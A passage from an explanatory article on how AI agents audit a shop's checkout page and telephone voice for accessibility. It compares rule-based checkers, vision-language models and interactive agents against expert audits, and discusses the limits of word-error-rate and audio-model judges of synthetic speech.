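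The Pay button has the opposite problem. The banner covers it, but it is still in the accessibility tree, so a customer using a screen reader hears "Pay, button" and can usually press it from the keyboard. A screenshot would show only the fault in the Pay button, and the tree would show only the fault in the icons.

### Order, focus and timing

The words in the tree can be correct and still be in a confusing order for the customer. If the agent writes the basket as a column of products followed by a column of prices, a sighted customer reads across the rows, but the screen reader says "Shoes, hat, $20, $15". The agent can read this sequence as text, although it has to judge whether the order makes sense. Software often leaves this judgement to people. Adobe Acrobat Pro, for example, marks a PDF's reading order as needing a manual check, according to *Benchmarking PDF Accessibility Evaluation*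 (2025).

Focus is the place on the page that receives keyboard input. When the customer removes the shoes, the button they pressed disappears, and the browser may move focus to the top of the page. The accessibility tree from before the action doesn't show this, so the agent has to press the button and check where focus goes.

If the bank declines the card, a red message may appear above the form for five seconds. A sighted customer notices it, but a screen reader won't announce it unless the agent has marked that part of the page to have its changes read aloud. To test this, the agent has to cause the error and record what the screen reader announces. *TaskAudit* (2025) applies this approach to mobile apps by having agents carry out tasks and look for accessibility errors that appear only in use.

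### Automated checkers and human audits

Developers usually start with a rule-based checker such as axe. Independent analyses cited in *Flow-A11y* (2026) estimate that such tools reliably detect about 30% to 57% of real failures to meet the WCAG standard.

*Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* (Mishra, Karthik and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods with expert audits of scholarly websites. Each of the 250 cases paired a saved page with one WCAG requirement, and the auditors had reported a problem in 78 of them. The vision-language model in the table received a screenshot and the accessibility tree, while the agents could also operate the page.

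| Method | Reported problems found | Keyboard problems found | Findings that matched the audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| axe-core | 28 of 78 (36%) | 0 of 10 | 90% |
| Vision-language model | 52 of 78 (67%) | 0 of 10 | 61% |
| Agents operating the page | 67 of 78 (86%) | 9 of 10 | 56% |

Axe-core, the engine behind axe, found 16 of the 17 problems with names, roles and values, the group that includes the unnamed icon button. It found only one of the eight problems with text alternatives for images and similar content, since a program can tell that a description exists but not whether it conveys what the image is for. Even with both the picture and the tree, the model found none of the places where a keyboard user couldn't reach a control or got stuck in one, which shows the limits of a static description.

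The last column probably understates the agents' accuracy, because the auditors may not have tested every requirement on every page. Of the agents' 53 unmatched findings, the researchers flagged 27 as possible real problems. If all 27 were real, 78% of the agents' findings would be correct. The agents also cost about ten times as much as the vision-language model in a comparable run.

Zhong, Mallavarapu and colleagues (2026), in *InterA11y*, found that agents can operate a page without raising so many false alarms. Their system combines detailed criteria with tools that press keys, follow the focus and record error messages. On 197 expert-labelled cases from real pages, it found 79.0% of the errors, and 93.1% of its reports were correct. The best earlier checker based on a language model found 44.4% of the errors, and the best general-purpose web agent found 36.0%.

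A separate test on 682 small examples measured what each part contributed. The starting point, an earlier checker, found 31.0% of the errors. Better criteria raised this to 64.2%, and adding the interactive tools raised it to 76.4%. The tools had a larger effect on false alarms, reducing the share of wrong reports from 31.1% to 9.4%. With them, an agent that suspects a keyboard trap can try to leave it before reporting it.

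Even a perfect WCAG checker would miss many of the problems people have. Wanscher and colleagues cite a study in which an earlier version of the guidelines covered only about half of the problems blind users encountered.

### Websites written and repaired by agents

Agents that build websites rarely check any of this unless told to. In *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 90 course catalogue, meal planner and travel journal sites. Eighty got a perfect score on functional tests. But three automated checkers found accessibility violations on every site, affecting an average of 80 elements per site. All 90 had text with too little contrast. Of the 30 meal planners, 27 had form fields without reliable names or labels, and eight had unnamed buttons.

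The agents seemed to know something about accessibility, since it came up in 39 of the 81 runs with readable reasoning. But they ran no accessibility checks in any of the 90 runs.

Three blind testers then tried one site of each kind. The checkers had flagged 15 elements on the meal planner, and the testers reported 10, 7 and 5 problems there. The checkers had flagged 25 elements on the travel journal, but the testers reported only 2 or 3 problems each. Three sites are too few for a firm conclusion, but the number of flagged elements seems a poor guide to how hard a site is to use.

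Huq and colleagues also had agents rebuild 24 of the sites with a general accessibility "Skill", a file of instructions that an agent can load for a particular kind of task. The average accessibility score rose from 88.1 to 92.1 out of 100, but the functional score fell from 97.4 to 78.4. A narrower Skill with scripts for checking contrast cut the share of elements with poor contrast from 12.5% to 4.0%, and the functional score fell by only 3.2 points.

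The blind testers also tried versions of the same three sites built with the general Skill. They reported 32 problems in total, down from 38. The gain is modest, and some of it could be due to chance, because agents produce noticeably different sites when given the same task twice.

### Transcribing synthetic speech

A screen reader turns an agent's text into speech on the customer's device, but some products generate the speech themselves. If the shop's agent sets up a telephone line that reads out orders, the recording is part of the agent's work, and a written script doesn't show how the recording sounds.

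The usual automatic check has a speech recogniser transcribe the recording and compares the transcript with the original text. If the transcript has S wrong words, D missing words and I added words, and the original has N words, the word error rate is

(S + D + I) / N

Suppose a voice should say "Your order total is forty dollars", but the transcript of its audio has "fourteen" instead of "forty". One of the six words is wrong, so the word error rate is 16.7%. This rate doesn't measure tone, so it would be zero if the voice said every word correctly but sounded mocking.

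The rate also includes the recogniser's own mistakes. In *Measuring the Verifier's Floor*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) ran recognisers on human recordings of the sentences they also gave to speech generators. The main recogniser missed 33% of very rare words in one collection of human speech and 67% in another. On the first collection, two speech generators appeared to get 10% and 13% of the very rare words wrong. These figures fell to 3% and 5% when the researchers counted an error only if two other recognisers also missed the word. A shop with unusual brand names could therefore get many false alarms.

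Recognisers can also hide errors, because they use context to infer the intended words. For *ASR-Roundtrip Evaluation Can Mask Context- and Convention-Dependent Reading Errors*, Luo and Wan (2026) listened to 110 Chinese news items chosen for text that is easy to misread. The voice made a mistake in 55 of them. In one, it read the snooker score 13-11 as a range, "thirteen to eleven", instead of the Chinese wording for a score, but the recogniser wrote "13-11", which matched the text. At least one transcript looked right in 46 of the 55 cases.

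Some recognisers hide far fewer mistakes than others. Luo and Wan had 97 recordings with a hidden mistake, made with two speech generators. The recogniser Qwen3-ASR produced the expected text for 40 of them, while Paraformer did so for only two. Transcribing clips of only the misread words also exposed 18 of the 46 hidden mistakes. A recogniser that is good at inferring the intended meaning can be worse for checking speech.

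Training a synthetic voice for transcription accuracy can make it less pleasant to hear. Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, trained a Korean call-centre voice mainly to produce speech that a recogniser could transcribe. Its character error rate fell from 2.9% to 2.2%, but its pitch became nearly monotone, and listeners ranked it last among the systems they compared. Training it instead on a few hundred choices by human listeners produced the most popular voice, with an error rate of 3.6%.

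### How well models judge speech

Two kinds of model are designed to assess the sound itself. Rating predictors estimate the average score that listeners would give a recording. Audio language models accept sound as input and answer questions about it, much as VLMs do with pictures.

Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Naturalness*, tested four models of each kind on 860 recordings. They introduced ten kinds of fault, such as cheerful speech about the death of a dog, and three linguists judged the recordings. The table shows the highest correlation between any model of each kind and the linguists' judgements.

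| Fault | Best rating predictor | Best audio language model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sound in a word | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Stress on the wrong syllable | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Emphasis on the wrong word | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Wrong intonation | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Unsuitable speed | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Distortion and glitches | 0.61 | 0.24 |

The rating predictors did best on glitches and speed, and the audio models on mispronounced words. Even the audio models' best result, a correlation of 0.51, is weak. Half of the recordings in each test had the fault, so the model was right at most 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures also overstate how well the models would usually do, because each comes from the best combination of model and instructions for that fault, and the faults were probably more obvious than those in ordinary synthetic speech. When asked to score all ten qualities separately,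 two of the four audio models gave nearly every recording full marks.

*Prominence and Boundary Strength Modulation in Speech Synthesis* (2026) found a similar weakness in the rating predictor UTMOSv2. Differences between speakers accounted for 90.3% of the variation in its scores, while differences between systems, which varied in how they handled stress and phrasing, accounted for 1.3%. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026) reports that listeners don't necessarily prefer the most human-sounding voice in a conversation, so a better prediction of naturalness might still not identify the best voice for the shop's telephone line.

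*A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, by Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026) at Salesforce, reports better results for audio models, but these are weak evidence that the models judge audio well. Gemini 2.5 Flash and three people rated 209 recordings, most of them full customer-support conversations, on eight qualities. On five of the qualities, Gemini agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with one another, but the people's ratings on those five barely agreed, with correlations of 0.01 to 0.17.

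Testing with deliberately damaged audio is more informative. When Sayyad and colleagues added harsh distortion to eight recordings, people gave all eight lower ratings for audio clarity, but Gemini's clarity ratings didn't drop for any of them. Gemini did mark down four for unnatural delivery, though people did not. An agent that used Gemini to check only clarity would have passed all eight.

### One product, several kinds of user

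In the earlier condition for when a trace is enough, R(s, e) was what a user perceives on device e. For the checkout page, e has to include the user's senses, any assistive software and how they give commands. The page meets a requirement only if it meets it for every kind of user the shop intends to serve, so there is no single "user's modality".

A repair for one group can make the page worse for another. Some people control a computer by voice and say the words they see on a button. Suppose the agent leaves "Pay" on the screen but changes the button's name in the accessibility tree to "Complete your purchase". A screen-reader user gets a clear description, but a customer who says "click Pay" may get no response, because the voice software uses the name in the tree. Huq and colleagues saw agents introduce such mismatches while trying to improve accessibility. The name "Pay for your order"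 would suit both customers because it contains the visible word, and a program can check that a button's name contains its visible text.

What an agent should check also depends on which parts of the experience the product controls. Customers choose their own screen reader, voice and speed, and many listen much faster than a sighted developer could follow. The shop controls the words, their order and how the page responds to the keyboard. An agent can check all of these through text if it operates the page, and would learn little more from a recording of one synthetic voice. On the telephone line, the shop chooses the voice and the customer hears exactly what the agent produced, so the agent has to check the sound. Until audio models improve, a person should also listen to it before customers do.
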